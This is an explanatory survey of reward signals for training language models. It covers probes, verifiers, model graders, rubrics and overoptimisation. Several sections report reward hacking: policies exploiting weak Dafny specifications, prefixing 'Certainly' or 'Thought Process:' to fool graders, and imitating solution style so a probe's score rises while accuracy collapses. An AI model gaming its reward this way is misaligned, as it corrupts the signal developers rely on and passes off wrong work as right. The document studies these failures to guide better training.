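A weak classifier can still improve a set of tasks. Take 1,000 valid code tasks, of which 152 are useful, and a probe that gets 65 percent of each class right. It flags 99 useful tasks and 297 useless ones, so 25 percent of the flagged tasks are useful, compared with 15 percent of the full set. Training that makes such tasks more common therefore pushes in the right direction. (The trained generator reached 22 percent. On these numbers, simply filtering the original generator's tasks with the probe would have done about as well, at the price of throwing away 60 percent of the valid ones.)

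Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how errors in a yes-or-no reward affect GRPO. What matters in their model is J, the share of good outputs that the reward accepts minus the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The average advantage of good outputs exceeds that of bad ones by

J / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is above zero, good outputs gain probability. If it is below zero, bad outputs do. Errors that leave J positive slow the learning down without changing where it ends up. Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards for a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

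J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so Wolf and colleagues' probes had a J between 0.19 and 0.32. On this theory, a policy trained with those probes would still learn, but slowly. This holds only while J stays above zero, and Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift during training. Drift is a real risk with a probe because its mistakes follow patterns in the text. If a probe overrates one style of task, the policy can move towards that style, and J then falls.

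Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although some harm training more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) showed in a simplified mathematical model that a wrong score below the policy's average usually does little harm, because the output loses probability anyway. Underrating a mediocre output can even help by keeping the policy from settling on it. They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each. A measure of accuracy that excluded the probably harmless mistakes usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the gains remained below 0.4.

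### Reward variance

Before training, developers can also measure how much a reward's scores differ across the policy's outputs. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 may rank four patches perfectly, but differences this small give training very little signal.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low variance in the reward makes learning slow, however accurate the reward is. Their lower bound on the time needed to improve by a given amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the bound.

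One experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a high-quality reward model in place of true human preferences. One training reward kept the true ranking of every pair of outputs but moved the scores closer together, giving a variance of 0.11. Another ranked only 66 percent of pairs correctly on the policy's own outputs but had a variance of 0.63. Training was much slower with the perfectly accurate reward than with the less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

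Razin and colleagues also found that an approximate reward can beat the true one early in training, which fits the result for PROPEL. With longer training, the gains from the approximate reward levelled off sooner, and they can reverse if the policy starts exploiting it. Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance but doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise in the training signal just as much. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a similar rescaling, so it can't make an uninformative difference between two scores informative.

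For code and mathematics, Wolf and colleagues fitted 48 versions of the probe for each solver, ranked them by balanced accuracy and calibration, and used variance to choose among the best. Measuring variance cost very little because it took only 512 outputs from the untrained generator and no solver trials.

Their evidence that it works is mixed. In 12 short training runs, each with a different probe, variance had a correlation of 0.74 with the gain in reward. Within the six mathematics probes the correlation was 0.95, but within the six code probes it was −0.20. The gain in question was also in the reward used for training, which can rise without more tasks becoming useful. The final results depend on how one counts:

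| Task and solver | Balanced accuracy | Reward variance | Gain in points | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code, 3 billion | 0.649 | 0.145 | 9.9 | 98% |
| Code, 7 billion | 0.622 | 0.116 | 7.3 | 138% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion | 0.611 | 0.008 | 17.2 | 69% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 0.660 | 0.033 | 11.3 | 68% |

The high-variance code probes produced larger relative gains, as Wolf and colleagues point out, but smaller gains in percentage points. Their variance also includes the −0.2 assigned to invalid tasks. A third of the original generator's code tasks were invalid, compared with 3 percent of its mathematics problems, so some of the extra variance in code may come from the validity check rather than the probe. Wolf and colleagues conclude that variance is a coarse check, useful for rejecting a probe that gives nearly every output the same score. Razin and colleagues'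 experiments are better evidence that variance matters beyond that.

### Concentration on one topic

After training with the smaller solver, about 74 percent of the tasks PROPEL's code generator wrote were about sorting and ordering, compared with 32 percent for the most common topic before training. One published example sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last total, which is just the sum of the list, so the sorting doesn't affect the answer. The solver got this task right in two of eight attempts, so it counts as useful, but it isn't obvious what a solver would learn from hundreds of tasks like it.

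Training is likely to narrow the range of outputs somewhat even with a faultless reward. In Rad and colleagues' model, training favours whichever kind of good output was most common at the start, until that kind crowds out the others. A probe's errors add to this narrowing, because the policy also gets more reward by moving to topics that the probe overrates.

Wolf and colleagues tried scoring each task with two probes and using the lower score, so that one probe's mistake could no longer earn a task a high reward. With the larger solver, the share of tasks on the most common topic fell from 67 percent with one probe to 54 percent with two, still well above the 29 percent before training. With the smaller solver, it fell from 74 to 69 percent, which is well within the variation between runs. The wording of the tasks became about as varied as before training, but the topics did not. The second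 probe also reduced the gain from training. With the smaller solver, 17.3 percent of tasks were useful, compared with 20.0 percent for the single probe.

A more targeted second probe did better. Wolf and colleagues ran the solver on tasks from the trained generator, collected those that the first probe had wrongly scored as useful, and fitted a second probe with these as negative examples. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward brought the most common topic back to 32 percent of tasks, with 15.3 percent of tasks useful. This result comes from a single run. The second probe also required new solver trials, which count as a relabelling cost. It failed when used as the only reward, because the generator shifted to very easy string-manipulation tasks, and the solver got 89 percent of them right on all eight attempts.

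The KL penalty limits the same tendency. Weaker penalties gave more useful tasks but less variety. At a coefficient of 0.02, the mathematics run collapsed completely, and Wolf and colleagues settled on 0.1 for mathematics and 0.05 for code. Finding these values took several training runs, which add to the method's cost even though the probe made each one cheaper to score.

### Reusing a probe with another generator

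The same labels can be reused if a probe works for more than one policy. Because the frozen reader works from finished text, it can score tasks from any generator, including one from a different developer. It is less certain that the scores remain useful, because *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, found that it matters in training whether the policy and the reward model come from the same base model.

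Wolf and colleagues replaced the generator with Mistral-7B and kept the probe, its Qwen reader and all other settings the same. For code, useful tasks rose from 5.2 to 9.6 percent, but valid tasks rose from 39.6 to 67.4 percent, so the useful share of valid tasks rose only from 13 to 14 percent. The validity check, which needs no probe, can account for nearly all of the gain in useful tasks. The result in mathematics was more encouraging, with useful problems rising from 7.4 to 26.4 percent, though they became less varied. A third generator, Phi-3.5-mini, had a smaller gain in code.

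A new solver, however, changes which tasks are useful. Wolf and colleagues labelled the tasks separately for each solver. In the intended use, the solver improves by training on the tasks, so labels from its earlier attempts go out of date even if the generator and probe stay the same.

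## How far can external verifiers and model graders themselves be trusted?

A probe learns the mistakes in its training labels. The verifiers and graders that supply those labels cost far more than a probe, but they also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in training rewards and found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct outputs, while test suites and model graders mostly err by accepting incorrect ones.

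### What a pass proves

A rule-based answer checker takes the final answer from a response, standardises its format and compares it with a reference answer. A pass proves only that the two match under the checker's rules, so a response with faulty reasoning can pass if its final answer is right. The checker can also reject a right answer written in a different form, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". In an audit by Xin (2026) that Gupta and Joshi describe, common maths checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of a set of rewritten answers, depending on which of four configurations was used, though every answer was mathematically identical to the reference. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

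Passing a test suite shows only that code works on the tested cases. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 29 percent. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan (2026) found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. Asking a language model to write better tests often failed, because 62 percent of the new tests rejected the correct patch.

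A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. Lean checks mathematical proofs, and Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes a specification, which formally states what the program must do. A pass proves that the program meets the specification on every input, but the specification may still fail to describe the intended task. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that listed 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

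### The Dafny experiment

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write verified Dafny programs from given specifications. The reward gave full credit for a program that verified and partial credit for one that only compiled. Over 430 training steps, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

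Tan then read the model's outputs on five of the held-out tasks. For a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be zero or more, so the model could satisfy it by returning 0 without solving the task, and it did. For another, about the area left on a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model simply called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs. The rise in reward therefore does not show that the model got better at writing verified programs.

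Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from such shortcuts. To remove the shortcuts, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of tasks on how faithful each specification was, how much it gave away and how difficult the task was. Only 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks passed the filter, including 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first run. When Tan repeated the training on the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower scores reflect harder tasks as well as fewer shortcuts.

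A later run used a 30-billion-parameter model, which was given the verifier's error messages and up to four attempts per task. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. (Tan's abstract gives 9.7 percent as the starting figure, but this appears to be the smaller model's final score.) The proof checker was therefore a useful reward once the specifications were better. But it took a model grader, which can also make mistakes, to judge which specifications were good enough.

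### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a share t of right outputs (its recall) and a share f of wrong ones (its false positive rate), and that its errors depend on nothing else about the output. An accepted output scores 1 and a rejected one 0, so a right output earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. If a share s of the outputs is right, the average reward is

m = s·t + (1 − s)·f

GRPO subtracts this average from each score, which leaves

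right output: t − m = (1 − s)·(t − f)

wrong output: f − m = −s·(t − f)

Rad and colleagues use J for the difference t − f. Right outputs score above average only when t exceeds f, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If t and f are equal, the reward carries no information about correctness.

If a quarter of the outputs on a task are right, and a grader accepts 80% of right outputs (t = 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3), the average reward is 0.425. Right outputs score on average 0.375 above that and wrong ones 0.125 below. With a perfect verifier, the gaps would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the grader's errors halve the signal but don't change its direction. Even a verifier that rejects four out of five right outputs gives them more reward on average than wrong ones if it accepts only one wrong output in 20.

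Measured values are often well above zero. These come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. MATH-500 is a standard set of 500 maths problems, and the rubric figures measure a weak grader against a panel of stronger models:

| Verifier | t | f | t − f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Model grader, MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Weak grader, medical rubrics | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
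| Weak grader, science rubrics | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Several experiments have tested the condition by deliberately corrupting rewards. Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi report, flipped the rewards on 40 percent of questions, so correct answers were rewarded 60 percent of the time (t = 0.6) and wrong answers 40 percent of the time (f = 0.4). A 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. When they flipped 50 percent, making t equal to f, the model failed to learn.

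The type of error matters as well as the gap. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments, clean rewards gave a final accuracy of 20.8 percent. With a gap of 0.3, accuracy was 16.0 percent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives. Part of the difference may arise because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When few outputs are right, accepting many wrong ones makes the rewards more variable, and dividing by a larger standard deviation shrinks the advantages.

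Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when training uses a KL penalty, because a weaker reward can't move the policy as far from its starting point. Suppose a policy is right 25 percent of the time and the penalty strength β is 0.5. Under Li and colleagues' formula for the best policy with such a penalty, a perfect verifier would raise this to 71 percent, but one with a gap of 0.5 would raise it to only 48 percent. Gupta and Joshi report losses from random errors of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, in one set of runs with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training.

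Two results don't fit the theory. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the rewards, although the gap was still 0.4. Completely random rewards, which have no gap, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards, and researchers disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of MATH-500. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a reward was informative.

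### Errors that follow a pattern

The derivation treats t and f as constants, but the policy can change them if the verifier's errors depend on some feature of the output. Suppose a grader is always right, except that it accepts any answer beginning with "Certainly". If 2 percent of wrong answers begin that way, f is 0.02 and the gap is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. But if the policy is right a quarter of the time, an answer earns 0.25 on average without the word and 1 with it. Training therefore makes the word more common, and f rises. Once every answer begins with "Certainly", t and f are both 1, and the policy can learn nothing more because every answer earns the same reward.

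In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built errors like this into an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6 percent with the clean checker, levelled off at 64.3 percent when the checker accepted anything containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6 percent when the accepted word was "python". The model trained with "Certainly" still did most of the sums properly and just added the word. Accuracy collapsed with "python" because the model learned to write something that looked like code and then invent its output.

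Patterned false negatives did less damage in these experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the policy stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with clean rewards. Egashira and colleagues also found that errors on one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a symmetrical version with more errors in total caused only a plateau. Lowering a verifier's overall error rate by correcting only some of its errors can therefore make it a worse reward.

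A policy doesn't exploit every systematic error in its reward. The original tests for MBPP, another set of short programming problems, let some wrong programs through, but such programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. This may be because a wrong program that passes one problem's tests doesn't help the policy pass another's. A phrase that gets wrong answers accepted on every question is much easier to learn. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader tended to accept answers that began like a piece of reasoning, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

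### Rules and graders in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and model-based verifiers on the same maths problems. More than 99 percent of the answers that the rule-based verifiers accepted were right, but average recall, the share of right answers accepted, was only 86 percent, and it fell to 78 percent on the hardest dataset. Recall also fell as the policy got stronger, because strong models solve complex problems whose answers rules handle badly.

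Because the rules were so reliable when they accepted an answer, Huang and colleagues sent only the rejected answers to a 1.5-billion-parameter model grader. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for rules alone, but training took 25.7 percent longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check by rule.

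Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small grader to be more accurate. On the answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But it did worse as a reward. The policy learned to fool it, and the best score was 55.6, barely above the score with the rules alone. Empty characters or garbled text could fool graders that wrote out their reasoning, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Graders that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no gaming.

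Accuracy still matters. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, graders that were at most 81 percent accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. If errors were random, a grader with 81 percent accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers would accept 81 percent of the right answers and 19 percent of the wrong ones. That gap of 0.62 should be more than enough to improve the policy.

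### Getting a finer score from a grader

The simplest model grader reads an output and writes a number, for example from 1 to 5, so many outputs get the same number. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a grader pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, one successful and one failed. The two attempts got the same score 27 percent of the time.

Their alternative uses the probability that the grader gives to each possible score:

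score = sum of (probability of each level × value of that level)

If the grader gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 4 a probability of 0.3, the score is their weighted average, 4.7. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 4.55, although the written grade would be 5 in both cases. Shum and colleagues' YES-or-NO score is the same idea with two levels. Kwok and colleagues used 20 levels and averaged over repeated runs and three separate criteria: whether the attempt met the task's requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of errors. Finer levels raised the share of pairs that the grader ranked correctly from 73.1 to 77.5 percent. In a separate test, the best single criterion gave 76.4 percent and all three together gave 78.3 percent.

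Finer scores break some ties in favor of the wrong attempt. Kwok and colleagues graded one pair of attempts 100 times. With whole-number scores on a five-point scale, the successful attempt came out ahead 12 times and tied 88 times. With 20-level scores, it came out ahead 77 times and behind 23 times. If a tie counts as half a success, that is an improvement from 56 to 77 out of 100. When the grader picked the best of five attempts at each command-line task, the success rate rose from 83.1 to 86.5 percent. Perfect selection would have given 92.1 percent.

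Kwok and colleagues added these scores to the ordinary reward in reinforcement learning. On a robot-control task, training with the ordinary reward alone took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate, and ended at 69 percent, compared with 76 percent when the scores were added. In mathematics, the scores could rank the reasoning in a group where every final answer was wrong, which correctness alone can't do, but they reduced the number of training steps by only about 10 percent.

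These figures are in training steps and exclude the compute used by the grader. The maths version compares answers in pairs. A group of eight answers, with two used as reference points for the rest, takes 21 comparisons, so the grader's compute may outweigh a 10 percent saving in steps.

### Rubrics and tools

A rubric reward combines a grader's verdicts on each item of a written checklist. It suits tasks such as medical advice, where a good answer has several parts and there is no single reference answer to match.

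Rubrics can fail because the grader misjudges a criterion or because the list leaves out something important. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* for evidence of both. The weak medical grader had a gap of 0.83 in a fixed test, but during training the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly rose from 39 to 65 percent. A strong grader showed no such trend. Yet when other graders compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78 percent of prompts. A better grader can reduce misjudgments but can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

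How developers write the rubric also matters. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a model trained using rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 when the rubrics were written without one.

Graders that use tools, such as web search or Zeng and colleagues' codebase search, still have to choose what to look up and interpret what they find. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that translates a maths answer into a formal statement and uses Lean to check a proof of it. The translation may be inaccurate even though Lean checks the proof exactly, and only 84.5 percent of the answers that passed were right. Even so, training with this check on the policy's majority answer worked almost as well as training with the true answers, with average scores of 35.4 and 35.6 in one comparison.

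Developers also use graders to subtract penalties during training or to decide when to investigate further, and the same errors affect those uses.

### Judgements without an answer key

Graders are least reliable on questions where experts disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given researcher's preference only 53 percent of the time. *TASTE* therefore keeps only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs is 77 percent.

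The best model in the August 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, and the lowest score was about 41 percent. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points, so almost all the models were indistinguishable from guessing. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting and 60 percent at its highest.

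The models' errors had clear patterns. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

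Those 18 same-question pairs matter most for training, because GRPO compares outputs written for the same prompt. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of all pairs and 69 percent of the other 74, which implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18. The sample is small, but a grader that consistently disagreed this often would push a policy towards worse proposals.

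### What each signal adds for its price

When a reference answer exists, a matching rule takes almost no compute to run, and a grader is most useful on the answers the rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter grader used this way, added 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6 percent more time per training step. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Another grader, xVerify, was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, but using it as the reward gained only 0.8 points over using the checker.

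Repairing a test suite may be a better use of money than adding a second signal. Rajan's automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 in total. Formal verification covers every input, but someone has to write the specification. In an extreme example from mathematics, Tan describes a team of experts who took a month just to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean.

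A model grader can score work that has no reference answer, test or specification, but on the hardest judgements, graders at every price tested so far add little information. Human experts do better but are very slow. In the TASTE project, four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every group of five questions. This took about 90 hours in all, or roughly one hour for each of the 92 pairs that passed the filter. At that rate, one researcher working full-time would need about five years to produce 10,000 labels for fitting a probe.

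## Why can an accurate probe fail as a training target?

A probe's accuracy applies to the kind of text developers tested it on, but training changes the policy's outputs. The policy learns to write more of whatever scores well, and its text can drift until the features that raise the probe's score no longer indicate good work.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate this with answer length. If the longer answers among the labelled examples are always better, a reward model fitted to those examples learns to score long answers highly, so training makes answers longer. Past some length the extra text adds nothing, but the score keeps rising. Length may also predict quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an uninformative answer doesn't improve it.

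Random errors are much less harmful, as with yes-or-no verifiers. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Outputs that score 2 points above average are then, on average, 1 point better than average, and those that score 4 points above are 2 points better. The noise halves the gain in quality from raising the score, but higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. For true quality to fall, the errors have to follow a pattern that the policy can exploit. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training, and that simulated monitors with random errors did better than real ones of similar accuracy.

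This is also why a probe can work well for choosing between outputs but fail as a reward. If the original policy writes a certain kind of misleading output once in a million attempts, a set of 16 attempts to choose from will include one on about one problem in 60,000. Training can reach such outputs gradually, because each update makes slightly misleading outputs more common and the next batch of rollouts starts from the updated policy.

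### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the true reward fell. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They optimised a policy against each small model and used the large model's score as the true reward. The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

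Two simple formulas fitted the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, which measures how far the outputs have moved. The gain in true reward is

best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. For best-of-n selection, where the developer samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives:

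| d | KL divergence | Outputs sampled (n) | Gain in true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

With these coefficients, the gain peaks at d = 2 and is gone at d = 4. A developer who samples 16 outputs per question has not reached the peak, and it would take millions of samples to lose the whole gain. The same coefficients put the peak at d = 20 in the reinforcement learning formula, but that doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because each method has its own coefficients and reinforcement learning used far more KL to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

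Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and the true reward at any given KL was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their training settings.

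Later work found the same pattern more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

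√min(log M, K)

Moving the policy further can increase true reward up to a KL of about log M, where M is the number of labels. Beyond that, the labels contain no information that could support a further gain, and the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Doubling this limit requires squaring the number of labels, for example from 1,000 to a million.

M comparisons can identify good outputs only among those compared. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 random outputs is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above.

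Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best achievable reward. For the smallest reward models, a curve proportional to log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues optimised by selecting and reweighting sampled outputs, and haven't yet tested the formula by training a policy. Their labels were also comparisons between two outputs, while most probes learn from yes-or-no labels. The formula still suggests that if a developer wants to train for much longer, collecting somewhat more labels beforehand won't be enough to make the training safe.

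### A probe for arithmetic puzzles

In all of these experiments, the proxy was a full language model that scored text. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran the corresponding test with a linear probe in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Their study is a small student project for a Stanford course. It covers one kind of puzzle, and they used the probe as a reward only with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Its advantage is that a simple program can check every answer exactly.

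In the Countdown puzzle, the model has to combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Given 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 if there is no readable answer.

Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained the model on the verifier's scores for 100 steps. They used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO in which the baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the other rollouts for the same problem. The model's accuracy on a small test set rose from 28.6 to 53.5 percent. They then fitted a probe to the trained model's activations at the token that ends its reasoning, just before it writes an answer. The probe's AUC was 0.98 on 406 new problems.

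The probe was very useful for choosing between answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts raised accuracy by 12.1 points, from 54.9 percent for a single attempt to 67.0 percent. Sampling only until an attempt scored above 0.95 did equally well with 6.3 attempts on average. When the system answered only the highest-scoring half of the problems, it was right 98 percent of the time. Results were similar for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with an AUC of 0.97 and a gain of 8.6 points from choosing among 16 attempts.

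### The same probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained two policies for 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward. Run A started from the model they had trained with the verifier. That model's outputs had supplied the probe's labelled examples. Run B started from the same model before any reinforcement learning. The verifier scored the outputs of both runs, but its scores had no effect on training.

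| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the true score stayed roughly level for the first 20 to 30 steps, then collapsed as the probe's score rose sharply. In run B, the true score fell from the start, which makes sense because the probe had not been trained on that model's outputs.

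Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the verifier figures as accuracy, but the figures seem to be average scores that include 0.1 for each readable wrong answer. If so, the real collapse in accuracy would be worse. In a separate evaluation of the first answer in each output, accuracy fell from 55.0 to 23.6 percent in run A and from 29.0 to 7.3 percent in run B. If 7.3 percent of answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0.1, the average is 0.166, the same as run B's final verifier score.

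The policies appear to have learned to copy the style of correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy searched the outputs for seven markers of a structured solution, including phrases such as "let me" and "step by step" and claims to have checked the answer. In the verifier-trained model, 15 percent of outputs had at least three of these markers, and the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32. After run B, every output had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the run B policy wrote (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

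This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The comparison is between run B and the verifier-trained model, which wasn't run B's starting point, so some of the difference in style may have existed before training with the probe reward. The correlation was also bound to shrink once all outputs had similar markers. Style also took different forms in the two runs, as run A's policy learned to write many answers in one output, while run B's learned to write a single answer early. A more direct test would be to add the phrases to wrong solutions and check whether the probe's score goes up. As a remedy, Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting the correct and incorrect examples in the same neutral prose before fitting the probe, but they haven't tried this.

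They also report that training changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model, but the evidence that the direction gained any control over correctness is weak. Before training, adding this direction to the activations affected accuracy no more than adding a random direction. After run A, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. Most of that gap came from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from 23.7 to 17.0 percent, while the probe's direction raised it only to 25.3 percent. The test used just 97 unfinished outputs.

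### Keeping the verifier in the reward

A probe can influence training without being the whole reward. In another run, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the verifier's. A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 then earns at most 0.099, while a correct answer with a probe score of 0.5 earns 0.5. A high probe score can no longer make up for getting the sum wrong, though the reward still favors correct answers written in the style that the probe scores too highly. First-answer accuracy was 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent when training on the verifier alone.

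In another run, the policy made eight attempts at each problem and training used only the four with the highest probe scores, though the verifier still supplied the reward. The run scored 59.8 percent. The average number of answers per output fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret as the policy learning to commit early to a good answer. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9 percent of outputs contained no answer.

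Neither gain is statistically significant when the analysis counts one output per problem. The more reliable result is that accuracy didn't collapse in either run, as expected, since both kept the exact verifier in the reward. But keeping the verifier also meant that the probe saved little. Multiplying the two scores requires a verifier score for nearly every rollout. Selecting by probe could in principle halve the verifier calls, since training ignores half of the rollouts, but the policy would have to generate two rollouts for each one used in training.

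### Using the probe as a baseline

The third alternative is to use the probe only for the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. In basic policy-gradient training, the average change to the weights is proportional to

average of (R − b) × ∇ log π(y)

Here y is an output, π(y) is the probability that the policy writes it, R is its reward from the verifier and b is the baseline. The term ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to change the weights to make y more probable. If b is the same for every output the policy might write, it multiplies the average of ∇ log π(y), and that average is always zero:

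Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible outputs. The outputs' probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the weights can't change that total.

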